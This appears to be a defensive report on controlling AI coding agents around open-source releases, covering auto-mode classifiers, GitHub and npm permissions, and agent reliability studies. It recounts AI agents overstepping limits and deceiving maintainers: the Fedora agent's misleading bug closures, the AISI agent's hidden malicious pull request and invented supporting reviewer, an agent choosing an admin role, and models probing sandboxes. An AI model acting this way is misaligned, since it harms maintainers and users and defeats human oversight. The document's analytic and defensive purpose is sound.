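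An SEAgent policy can also require the user's approval for a call instead of blocking it. If the user answers "always allow this pattern", SEAgent adds a permanent exception that takes priority over the general policy. A user who chooses this answer to get rid of a prompt weakens rules that are supposed to be mandatory.

### Asking a person

Both systems leave some decisions to people, who approve nearly every request. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the rate had risen to 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high rate alone does not prove carelessness. The study described earlier is better evidence, because its testers rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

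The same study shows that a tired reviewer adds little to an automatic check. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked six that auto mode had allowed, so requiring approval from both for every command would have raised the total to 943.

People do object when a question is worth their attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are presumably about taste or approach rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans. A maintainer is therefore more likely to make a useful decision about "release version 4.2 with these changes" than about each of the forty commands leading up to it.

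### Letting a second model decide

Auto mode compromises on the principle that ordinary code should decide, because its classifier, though separate from the agent, is still a language model. As reported earlier, it wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls and misses 17% of real cases of overreach. Anthropic also tested it on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders, and it missed 5.7%. The quick first stage alone missed 1.8%, so the second stage let about 39 more attempts through.

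Anthropic has supplemented the classifier with firmer limits. When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code sets aside any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, because such a rule would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks. To carry out one of these actions, the user has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. The classifier also receives some facts that the agent cannot supply or distort, such as whether a push is going to a public or private destination.

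Work that one agent hands to another needs an extra check. A sub-agent treats its instructions as the user's wishes, so it would treat a task that the main agent invented as fully authorised. The classifier therefore judges the task before the handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user said. It checks again when the sub-agent returns, in case the sub-agent read an injected instruction while working. If this second check finds a problem, the classifier only attaches a warning to the result.

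In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. This clearly violated least privilege. Auto mode blocked the change because the role did not match the request. A fixed rule could also have blocked it, but only if somebody had listed the role in advance.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the study with testers, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A release that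 thousands of projects will install warrants the same review.

### What code hosts and registries enforce

An open-source project can use many of these ideas without building an issuer, because GitHub and npm already provide parts of one. At the start of every build job, GitHub creates a token that works only in that project's repository. The token expires when the job finishes, and no job on GitHub's own machines can last more than six hours. Most events that the token causes don't start further workflows, so an agent usually can't start another build by pushing code from inside a build job.

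GitHub sets the token's permissions by starting with the default for the organisation or repository, then applying whatever the workflow file specifies for the whole workflow and for the individual job. If a pull request from a fork started the workflow, GitHub reduces any write permissions to read-only, unless the project has turned on a setting that allows write access.

Few projects seem to have used these settings carefully. Parkinson and colleagues cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. The figure covers unused permissions, not misuse. Maintainers may never have noticed the extra permissions, because a job with too many still runs, while a job with too few fails at once. For the library, the job that runs the tests needs only read access, and a separate job can open the pull request.

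Until recently, anyone who could write to a repository could also start its workflows. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of rules that separate the two permissions. Actor rules control who may start a workflow, and can cover particular users, roles, GitHub's Copilot and Dependabot. Event rules control which events may start one. A project could let a dependency agent push to a branch but allow only maintainers to start a release job. The rules also have an evaluate mode, which records what they would have blocked without blocking it.

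Event rules matter most for contributions by outsiders. One GitHub trigger runs a pull request's checks without the project's secrets, while another, "pull_request_target", can run a workflow with them. In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub (2026) gives the example of an organisation that forbids the second trigger, so that outsiders' contributions can only start jobs without secrets or write access. A project can also require a maintainer's approval before an outsider's build jobs run, and an approving review before anyone merges into its main branch.

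GitHub now applies a similar separation to agents. Its Agentic Workflows tool lets maintainers describe a task in plain English and have a coding agent carry it out in a build job. The tool has been available on the Free, Team and Enterprise plans since 28 October (Rojas, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, 2026). The agent has read-only access by default, and separate jobs with their own permissions make the changes. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns that these protections do not cover workflows whose authors grant write permissions directly or add custom jobs.

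The largest improvement for releases is to stop storing a publishing token. With trusted publishing, npm accepts a release from a particular build job after the code host confirms the job's identity, and the job gets a short-lived credential. If the library used this, the parser's install script would find no publishing token on the maintainer's machine. The maintainers should still publish in a separate job from the ones that install and test, because code running in the publishing job could use its credential.

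Staged publishing requires a maintainer to approve a package before npm releases it. GitHub recommends limiting the build job to staging, so that npm rejects any attempt by the job to publish directly. The maintainer can download and inspect the package before approving it. According to npm's *Staged publishing*, the approver needs only two-factor authentication and permission to publish the package, so a sole maintainer can approve her own release. The approval step therefore protects against a misled agent or a stolen job credential, but it doesn't guarantee review by a second person. There is also no minimum waiting period, so a maintainer can approve a release seconds after it is staged.

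npm is gradually introducing batch approval as well, which lets a maintainer approve up to 100 packages with one confirmation and one authentication step. This is convenient for someone who releases many related packages together. But it also makes it easier to approve a bad release along with 99 good ones, and Claude Code's users show what happens when people approve things in bulk.

| Control | What it limits | Position in late 2026 |
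|---|---|---|
| Build-job token | Access to one repository until the job ends | Automatic, but the project sets the permissions |
| Read-only jobs for forks | What an outsider's code can change | Default; a setting can undo it |
| Actor and event rules | Who and what can start a build job | In public preview since June |
| Protected branch | Direct changes to the main code | The project has to switch it on |
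| Trusted publishing | The need for a stored publishing token | The project has to set it up |
| Staged publishing | Release without a maintainer's approval | Available since May; the project has to set it up |

Most of these controls depend on each project choosing to use them. LeMagIT's *CI/CD : GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques* (2026) argues that GitHub's strategy will work only if the whole ecosystem adopts its tools. The library's maintainers can secure their own releases in an afternoon, but they can't do this for the 34 packages they install.

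### Withdrawing privileges after an alert

Short leases also make privileges easier to withdraw. When a detector raises an alert, it can notify the issuer, which refuses new requests from that session, stops renewing its leases and revokes the tokens already issued. In Progent's terms this is a narrowing, so it is safe to apply automatically. Restoring the privileges is an expansion and should need a person's approval, because otherwise an attacker could wait for the restriction to end.

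Revoking a token takes effect immediately only if the resource checks with the issuer on every call. Some resources check only the token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. An agent working at the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, about 160 actions an hour, could take about 50 more actions with a 20-minute token and almost 1,000 with a six-hour token. Revocation also cannot recall a published release or a leaked secret.

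However, false alarms now stop legitimate work. The code host in the earlier example gets about 1,000 false alerts a day and fewer than ten true ones. If every alert cut off an agent completely, the host would halt more than 100 legitimate sessions for each harmful one.

Withdrawing only the most dangerous privileges would interrupt far fewer honest sessions than withdrawing all of them. Suppose one honest session in 50 needs to publish something. If an alert removed only the right to publish, it would interrupt about 20 of the 1,000 falsely flagged sessions, and the rest could carry on editing and testing. The dependency agent's work would not normally be affected. This approach would not prevent harm that needs no special privilege, such as flooding projects with pull requests, so the host would have to match the restriction to the kind of alert.

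Auto mode stops an agent only after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. An agent whose legitimate action is blocked will often try something similar, so one false denial can lead to others. At a false denial rate of 0.4%, if each of the agent's next two attempts had a 50% chance of being blocked too, one in 1,000 harmless calls (0.004 × 0.5 × 0.5) would start a run of three denials. A session with 100 harmless calls would then have almost a 10% chance of stopping for no good reason. If false denials were independent, only about one in 16 million harmless calls (0.004³) would start such a run. The limit of 20 affects very long sessions, because 5,000 harmless calls would produce 20 false denials on average.

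An operator can measure this disruption before enabling alert-driven withdrawal by recording for a few weeks which sessions would have lost which privileges. GitHub's evaluate mode offers a similar test for workflow rules. If the dependency agent would have lost its publishing rights twice, both times during a routine update, the maintainers could enable the rule with little disruption. If it would have lost them during an urgent security release, the maintainers would need a way to restore them quickly, and one of the two volunteers would have to be available to do so.

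## Agents that arrive as outside contributors

The library's maintainers can decide what their own dependency agent may do, but they have much less control over an agent that a stranger runs. They don't issue its credentials or see its trace, and they may not know that it is an agent. They can only judge the account and its contributions, then decide what the account may do next. Three incidents in 2026 tested that judgement.

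### Kai Gritun: 103 pull requests from a new account

Someone created a GitHub account under the name Kai Gritun on 1 February 2026. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), the account opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within days, and 22 projects accepted 23 commits from it. Some of these projects are important to the JavaScript and cloud industries.

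Kai Gritun was an AI agent, but its GitHub profile did not mention this. Nolan Lawson, a developer at the security company Socket who also maintains the PouchDB database, found out in the second week of February because the agent emailed him. It introduced itself as autonomous, offered to work on PouchDB, and cited its six or more merged pull requests at OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant.

Nobody reported anything malicious in the code, and human reviewers had approved it. Socket was worried about the account, which also advertised paid help with OpenClaw. It called the activity "reputation farming", which means contributing in order to look trustworthy. In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, a contributor using the name Jia Tan spent years earning trust before adding a backdoor. Socket argues that an agent could now do this much faster. That is plausible, but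 Kai Gritun had only one or two commits accepted in each of 22 projects, which gave the account far less authority than Jia Tan gained in XZ Utils.

### Fedora: seven weeks on a trusted account

The account in the second case had a legitimate history with Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. Its owner had been reporting and discussing bugs there since at least 2016, according to *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026). In spring 2026, an agent used the account to assign itself dozens of bugs in packages that the owner did not maintain. It closed other bugs with comments that repeated the original report or were plausible but misleading.

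A related GitHub account submitted an incorrect fix to Anaconda, Fedora's installer. A maintainer objected, and the agent kept replying with new justifications until the maintainer gave in and merged the fix. The Anaconda team later reverted the change, but code from two related pull requests had already shipped in version 45.5, as It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* reports.

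Adam Williamson, of Fedora's quality assurance team, raised the alarm on 27 May. He then went through the account's history and dated the first suspicious change to 7 April, 50 days earlier. Nothing he found looked outright malicious. The installer team had at first taken the agent for a keen new contributor. Its replies were a little strange, but it answered questions and responded to objections.

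Another Fedora contributor, Kevin Fenzi, removed the account from its groups so it could no longer reassign or close bugs. Williamson checked the affected bugs and warned other projects that had received code from related accounts. This work was harder because one of the GitHub accounts had disappeared and its comments carried the placeholder name "ghost". Removing an account stops it from doing more harm but can make the damage harder to trace, so a project should save a list of the account's contributions first.

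The account's owner told Williamson that someone had stolen his credentials. Williamson could not confirm this. The GitHub account the owner now claimed as his was an hour old, and his recent emails did not read like his earlier ones. Fedora therefore had to clean up without knowing whether it was dealing with the owner, a thief or the agent.

### The AI Security Institute: malicious code and an invented reviewer

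In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned online actions across 10 of the runs. Nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 included at least one such action, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent wrongly concluded that a real open-source project, myNetwork, would help it complete the exercise. It opened a pull request there containing hidden malicious code.

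Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to contribute to, noticed the code and posted a warning. Reuters (2026) reports that the account behind the pull request insisted the code was harmless, and that a second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, agreed. The agent controlled both accounts. Demir thought he was arguing with people and began to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude to help assess it, which confirmed his suspicion, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

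The agent's trace would have settled the argument. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes after its own reply to make the support look independent. Only AISI had the trace, and nobody there was reading it at the time.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on the morning of 28 July, when a general security tool flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that the most serious run lasted 34.5 hours and that AISI later reviewed all 212,840 messages from the exercise. AISI plans to add monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

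This case is poor evidence of how often ordinary agents do such things, because the filters were off and a mistake in the instructions had ruled out the intended solution. It is much better evidence about the project's defences, because the maintainer and Demir did not know a test was under way. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

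| Case | What a maintainer could see | What took a wider view | Time until someone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai Gritun | A competent change from a new account | The same account at work in 95 repositories | Within two weeks |
| Fedora | Odd but plausible patches and replies | Dozens of bugs taken over in unrelated packages | 50 days |
| AISI | Suspicious code, praised by a stranger | One operator behind both accounts | Less than 34.5 hours for Demir, up to three days for AISI |

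Much of the wider evidence about Kai Gritun and the Fedora account was public, but someone had to look for it. A volunteer has no reason to research every stranger who fixes a small bug. The code host could search for such evidence automatically, but it might also flag the many honest people who make the same small fix across projects.

### What an account's history is worth

Many projects give more access to people who have contributed good work. This was reasonable when a useful change took a person hours, because few people would put in that effort just to build a false reputation. With an agent, a person can build one with little effort.

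The maintainers of OpenClaw, the project Kai Gritun's reference came from, had this problem early. The project gave contributors badges based on their number of merged pull requests. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), the maintainer Vincent Koc explains that people began to duplicate other contributors' pull requests to earn more merges and look credible. Some contributors had hundreds of pull requests open at once.

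Suppose the library's maintainers gave write access to anyone with five merged contributions anywhere on GitHub. Kai Gritun had 23 accepted commits from 103 pull requests, or about 22%. At that rate, it would have qualified after about 22 pull requests, which would have taken roughly three days. Requiring five merges in the library itself would be better, since the maintainers would see all of the work and control how quickly they merged it. But the Fedora account also had a long local history, and if its owner's story is true, that history was the genuine work of someone other than whoever was then using the account.

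An attacker can also exploit a developer's reputation without stealing their account. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026) describes repository owners who list well-known developers as co-authors of their commits. GitHub lets them do this by including an email address in the commit message, even if the developer wrote none of the code.

A contributor's history is still a good enough test for granting minor privileges. GitHub now lets a project cap how many pull requests each user without write access can have open at once, and an agent's pull requests count toward its user's limit. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* describes plans to lift the cap automatically for people who have had a pull request merged in the project, have an old enough account or belong to an organisation. Kai Gritun could have passed the merge test in 22 projects. That would have left somebody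 a few more pull requests to close, so a weak test is acceptable here, though it would not be for granting a publishing token.

The cap has two gaps. Kai Gritun averaged barely more than one pull request per repository, so a limit of three would have had little effect on it. GitHub acknowledges this gap and is exploring controls that work across repositories. The other gap is that an operator can use multiple accounts. Someone with 20 accounts could have 60 pull requests open in a project that allows three per person.

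In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities to gain influence. Reid and colleagues explain that a reputation system is vulnerable if it treats the number of endorsements as a sign of trust and cannot tell when they all come from one party. The second account at myNetwork was a very small Sybil attack, and it nearly persuaded Demir that he was wrong.

Nobody seems to have measured how easily an agent's reputation can be inflated on code hosts, but researchers have studied this in a similar system. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries in which AI agents rate one another, and it has been in use on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) identified groups of reviewers that appeared to share a source of funds and removed their ratings, which left many agents with none. *AgentValve* (2026) puts the share of rated agents left without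 ratings at 15.8% on Ethereum, 77.9% on a second blockchain and 86.8% on a third. A single top rating could lift the median agent over a typical trust threshold, and submitting one on Ethereum cost about five cents.

A merged pull request is harder to fake than one of these ratings because a maintainer has to accept it. However, the researchers could identify linked accounts by tracing money between them, and free GitHub accounts leave no payment records to trace.

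*AgentValve*, which deals with payments, uses a defence that could also suit open-source projects. Honest members each extend a limited amount of trust, and newcomers can share only what they receive:

total trust in a group ≤ sum of the trust that outsiders extend to it

If an operator fools a maintainer into endorsing one fake account, and that endorsement allows three open pull requests, the operator gets three in total, even after creating another 50 accounts that endorse one another. The defence depends on honest members being hard to fool and on the project ignoring endorsements from people it doesn't know.

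### Disclosure, identity and sponsors

Projects have begun to write rules for AI contributions. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub. Among the policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9% forbid it. Permission is usually conditional, and 67.3% of the policies require heavy human involvement, such as testing the change and being able to explain it.

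The simplest condition is disclosure, which 48.8% of the policies require. When contributors are honest, disclosure helps reviewers look for the mistakes that models tend to make. It doesn't help when an operator keeps quiet, as Kai Gritun's did. The rules also conflict, so a newcomer who has learned one project's rule can easily break another's. Apache Kafka asks contributors to credit AI tools in the commit message, while the Requests project tells them to remove any such credit.

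Policies are stricter about conversation than about code, and 27.8% forbid AI-written comments. This makes sense given the Fedora case, where the agent's replies did as much damage as its patch. The policies are weakest on enforcement. The project behind the testing tool Vitest labels contributions that seem fully automated and closes them after three days unless a real person responds. That should clear out abandoned pull requests, but the agent at myNetwork would probably have passed, since Demir took it for a human.

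Verified identity would solve some of these problems. Reid and colleagues recommend allowing each person at most one root credential and linking every agent to a person, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. Under such a system, Demir could have seen that the two accounts had one owner, but not whether the code was safe. The system would not have helped Fedora if the credentials were stolen, because the thief would have taken over a verified identity.

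Two-factor authentication is a simpler defence against theft, but even this has proved difficult for Fedora. It's FOSS reports that contributors discussed making it mandatory after the XZ attack in 2024, but in the end only recommended it to packagers with especially broad access. The bug tracker has its own login system, which may not support two-factor authentication. One developer leaves it off for his Fedora account, which he considers among his most sensitive, because it doesn't work properly with another login tool he uses.

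Another approach is to accept contributions only from people whom a trusted contributor has vouched for. *Vouch* (Willison, 2026) describes a system by the developer Mitchell Hashimoto that works this way. If an agent misbehaves, maintainers can contact the person who vouched for it. Projects can also "denounce" bad contributors, which blocks them. Ghostty, a terminal program, publishes its list of denounced users so that other projects can use it. But a shared blocklist can punish the wrong person. For example, the owner of the Fedora account could have been put on one for something a thief did.

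Most projects that want accountability rely on the contributor instead, and 43.4% of the policies make the human responsible for the whole contribution. Fedora had such a policy, but it was useless once the account's owner denied any involvement, because there was nobody else to hold responsible. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, had a similar problem when an agent published an attack on him after he rejected its code. He had no person to hold responsible until the agent's operator came forward. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* links to a later post about the operator coming forward.

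### Judging the code instead of the contributor

If accounts are poor evidence, a project can try to ignore them and check software without trusting its author. One way is signed provenance, a record of which repository and build job produced a package. It lets a user confirm that a release came from the published source code, but that code may itself be bad. If myNetwork's maintainer had merged the pull request, the next release could have had valid provenance. A package can also be tampered with and still pass the check. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* reports malicious npm packages with valid signatures.

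Somebody therefore has to review the change. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, doesn't mind whether a person or an agent wrote the code, as long as the contributor has thought about the feature. He asks for screenshots that show testing and for the transcript of the contributor's work with the agent. The transcript gives the maintainer part of the trace that outsiders normally lack, but the contributor chooses what to send and could edit it. Screenshots can also be faked. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a mentor who received AI-generated pictures of an interface that did not exist.

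Evidence that the maintainer produces is more reliable. Demir ran the suspicious code in an isolated container, so there was no need to decide who was telling the truth. Gooding reports that the test briefly let the agent run commands inside the container, but that the agent didn't escape or obtain any credentials. Anyone who copies Demir's approach should keep anything worth stealing off the test machine.

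Review also fails when the reviewer gets tired. Fedora's maintainer correctly objected to the installer patch, then gave way to a contributor that could argue indefinitely. A project can prevent this by letting reviewers close a pull request without winning the argument. Many projects already do. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions in project policies, and 91 of them were to close the pull request with little or no review.

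Another model can help review contributions, and OpenClaw's maintainers use AI tools to review those made by AI. But the AISI agent also hid instructions for coding agents in a bug report on another project by myNetwork's developer. A reviewing agent should therefore have read-only access to the code and no access to secrets. The library's maintainers could use it to find problems, but they shouldn't treat its approval as a reason to merge.

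### Keeping agents out

Rules against agents have the same weakness as disclosure, since a maintainer has to recognise the agent first. Fifteen of the 281 policies forbid AI for any kind of contribution, and Hora and colleagues counted 26 measures that ban fully autonomous agents. Such a ban still lets a maintainer close an obvious case without debating the code's merits, but it mostly affects operators who read and follow the rules, who pose the least risk to a project.

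A ban on all outside contributors is far easier to enforce. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) describes settings that let a project accept pull requests only from collaborators, or turn them off entirely. Either setting would have prevented Kai Gritun and the AISI agent from opening a pull request. Fedora's bug tracker would still have been exposed, because the agent there was using a member's account.

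The main argument for excluding agents is that they take up volunteers' time. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes maintainers whose inboxes were full of agent-written security reports that lacked specific details. The cURL project, which makes a tool for transferring data, ended its paid programme for security reports in January after the valid share fell to about 5%, which meant volunteers had to read about 20 reports to find one real problem. Better controls would help, but they take time to set up and maintain, and a project with two volunteers may reasonably decide that it can't spare that time.

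Afroz and colleagues tried to measure the pressure on 294 popular projects by using contributions from 2023 and 2024 to predict those in 2025, then comparing the prediction with what happened. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than predicted, or about 520 extra a week in total. That averages fewer than two per project, but the burden was uneven. At Kibana, a tool for displaying data, the weekly average rose from 364 pull requests to 545 in a year.

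People who contributed only once fared worst. Their merge rate was 18.18% below the prediction, falling from about half of their pull requests to about 40%. They accounted for only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, so the rise came almost entirely from people who contributed repeatedly. The study cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes in 2025, and it doesn't show whether newcomers' work got worse or maintainers became less willing to accept it. Newcomers' chances of getting a pull request merged had already fallen before the incidents of 2026 gave projects more reason to be suspicious.

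Banning agents also excludes good work. Willison (2026) quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel, as saying that AI-generated security reports had recently gone from obvious rubbish to real and useful. At OpenClaw, many of the merged first-time contributions came from non-developers who had used an agent to solve their own problems.

Eugene Neelou, of the security company Wallarm, told CSO Online that the long-term answer is machine-verifiable governance of software changes, with checks on where a change came from, rules that software enforces, and contributions that others can audit. His argument is strong because such controls don't depend on anyone correctly guessing a stranger's intentions. If the build job for an outsider's pull request has no secrets, the outsider can't use it to steal them, whether they are a student or an agent. But no automatic rule can yet decide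 whether a plausible patch is correct, so people would still have to review patches, and that review failed at Fedora.

Afroz and colleagues also asked 229 open-source practitioners which measures they would likely adopt. The survey did not cover the burden on newcomers, so that column of the table is based only on reasoning.

| Measure | Effort for the project | Cost to an honest newcomer | Likely to adopt |
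|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests and scans | Low | Has to fix failures before getting any help | 73% |
| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs | Low | May lose a good change without a hearing | 71% |
| Checking that contributors understand their work | Medium | Has to answer questions | 67% |
| Mandatory disclosure of AI use | Low | Has to learn each project's rule | 63% |
| Flagging by account age and activity | Medium | Faces suspicion for being new | 58% |
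| Verified identity or endorsement | High | Gives up anonymity or has to find a sponsor | 39% |

Practitioners prefer measures that save review time. Verified identity or endorsement has the least support in the table, but only about 29% said they were unlikely to adopt it, and 32% were neutral. Afroz and colleagues worry that low-effort defences will gradually close projects to the newcomers who would have become their next maintainers. This is a danger for a library with two volunteers, who will need successors.

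The library's maintainers can stay open to outside contributors if they give them very little access to misuse. Anyone could have up to three pull requests open from a fork, and tests on them would run without secrets. The maintainers would close anything they didn't understand, and they wouldn't give an account publishing rights however many of its pull requests they had merged. If the queue still grew faster than they could read it, they could restrict pull requests to collaborators for a few weeks and announce a reopening date. These limits would delay honest newcomers, but they would keep an agent with a manufactured reputation from using it to gain anything more than a place in the queue.

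## What unpredictable behaviour does to each control

An operator can fix an agent's task, tools and permissions and still not know what the agent will do. The dependency agent might update the parser in six steps one Monday and need sixty the next. Some of this is chance, and the rest comes from the task and its surroundings, model updates, the length of the session and the influence of other agents. Most of the variation is harmless, but it affects every control described so far.

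### The same agent on the same task

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token, the same prompt can produce different outputs, because tiny rounding differences can change which token ranks first. These differences depend on the hardware and on what else the model is processing.

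Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 bugs. Two runs on the same bug often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to try different solutions. One agent, using the model DeepSWE-preview, fixed 34.4% of the bugs on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it fixed 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail across two equivalent runs of another model at temperature zero.

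Agents' actions vary between identical runs, as do the outcomes. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave agents only three tools for answering questions, and they still used 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten identical runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured the consistency of tool order and tool inputs for six models on 19 small office tasks. On a scale where 1 means identical, tool order scored 0.87 and inputs scored 0.69. The differences in inputs were mostly harmless, such as a differently worded search. They still make attacks harder to detect, because most of the attacks that Zavrak studied kept the same tools but changed the inputs and results, which is the part of the trace that already varies most.

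Most of these models are now old. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released up to mid-2026, running each task five times. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency p, they score its consistency as

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency stayed low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. *EvoWeb* (2026) reports steadier results for one recent model. Over three repeats of a whole benchmark, Claude Fable 5's average grade had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. However, a maintainer has to deal with single runs, which can vary even when the average over many tasks is steady.

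Rare behaviour is the hardest to measure. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, under written rules about which data they could use. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times with the same prompt and budget. Ten of the 312 runs (3.2%) broke the rules, with between zero and five of these runs in each combination. At that overall rate, a trial of ten runs would show no violation 72% of the time. Even 52 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of more than 5%, and a dependency agent that runs weekly needs a year to complete that many. The seven highest-scoring runs all broke the rules, so an operator who keeps the best of several attempts is likely to pick a run that broke them.

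### Hard tasks and small changes in wording

Difficulty was the clearest warning sign in OpenAI's data. In its hacking test, 22% of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to take part when they had a larger reasoning allowance, which gave them longer to look for other approaches.

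An agent that has run out of ideas can't easily tell whether its task is impossible or just unsolved. The dependency agent would be in this position if no change to the library's code made the new parser pass the tests. Its operator would at least have some warning, since repeated test failures appear in the trace well before any attempt to get around them.

Other influences are harder to anticipate. Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents coped well with technical faults, such as a tool timing out, but did worse when someone reworded their instructions without changing the meaning. The software around the model also affects its behaviour. After its incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model compromised infrastructure during the hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. A safety test in one setting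 may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in another.

### Rerunning the incidents

Anthropic investigated its incidents partly by resampling, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in a recorded session to see what else it might have done. The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of these reruns, so its restraint in the real incident may have been mostly luck.

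The model might still have stopped soon afterwards. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, half of the runs would end within about 120 actions. If the decisions were strongly correlated, some runs could continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Another Claude model made up the tool results in these reruns, which is another reason to treat 5.5% as approximate.

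Small additions to the record had large effects. The research model always stopped when Anthropic started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when the statement called it a simulation. Proof that the target was a genuine business hardly changed Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which it acted against the target from about 69% to 23%. In nearly all of the remaining 23%, it only read data.

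Reminders wore off quickly. Anthropic inserted a message telling Claude Mythos 5 to leave alone any system that its task did not name. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. An instruction given at the start of a long session may therefore have little effect by the time the agent needs to follow it.

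Long sessions seem to make failures more random in general. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of several 2025 models into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned and acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, even among runs of the same task. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. The researchers expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

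Mythos 5 doesn't fit that description very well. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of the runs, which is a strong tendency rather than an accident. The result surprised Anthropic because it had never run a test that combined the lack of a permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the environment was real. Repeating old tests would expose more random failures, but finding a tendency like this one requires a new kind of test.

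### What a model update changes

Anthropic ran the same exercise with seven other models. It also gave all eight models ordinary coding and data tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking the boundary of their sandbox.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
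| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer models mostly behave better, but the safest models differ between the two columns. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, yet it did severe harm in a third of the hacking exercises. An operator who had tested only one of these situations could not have reliably predicted behaviour in the other. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also did severe harm in the hacking exercise only when they believed, correctly, that some part of the situation was fake.

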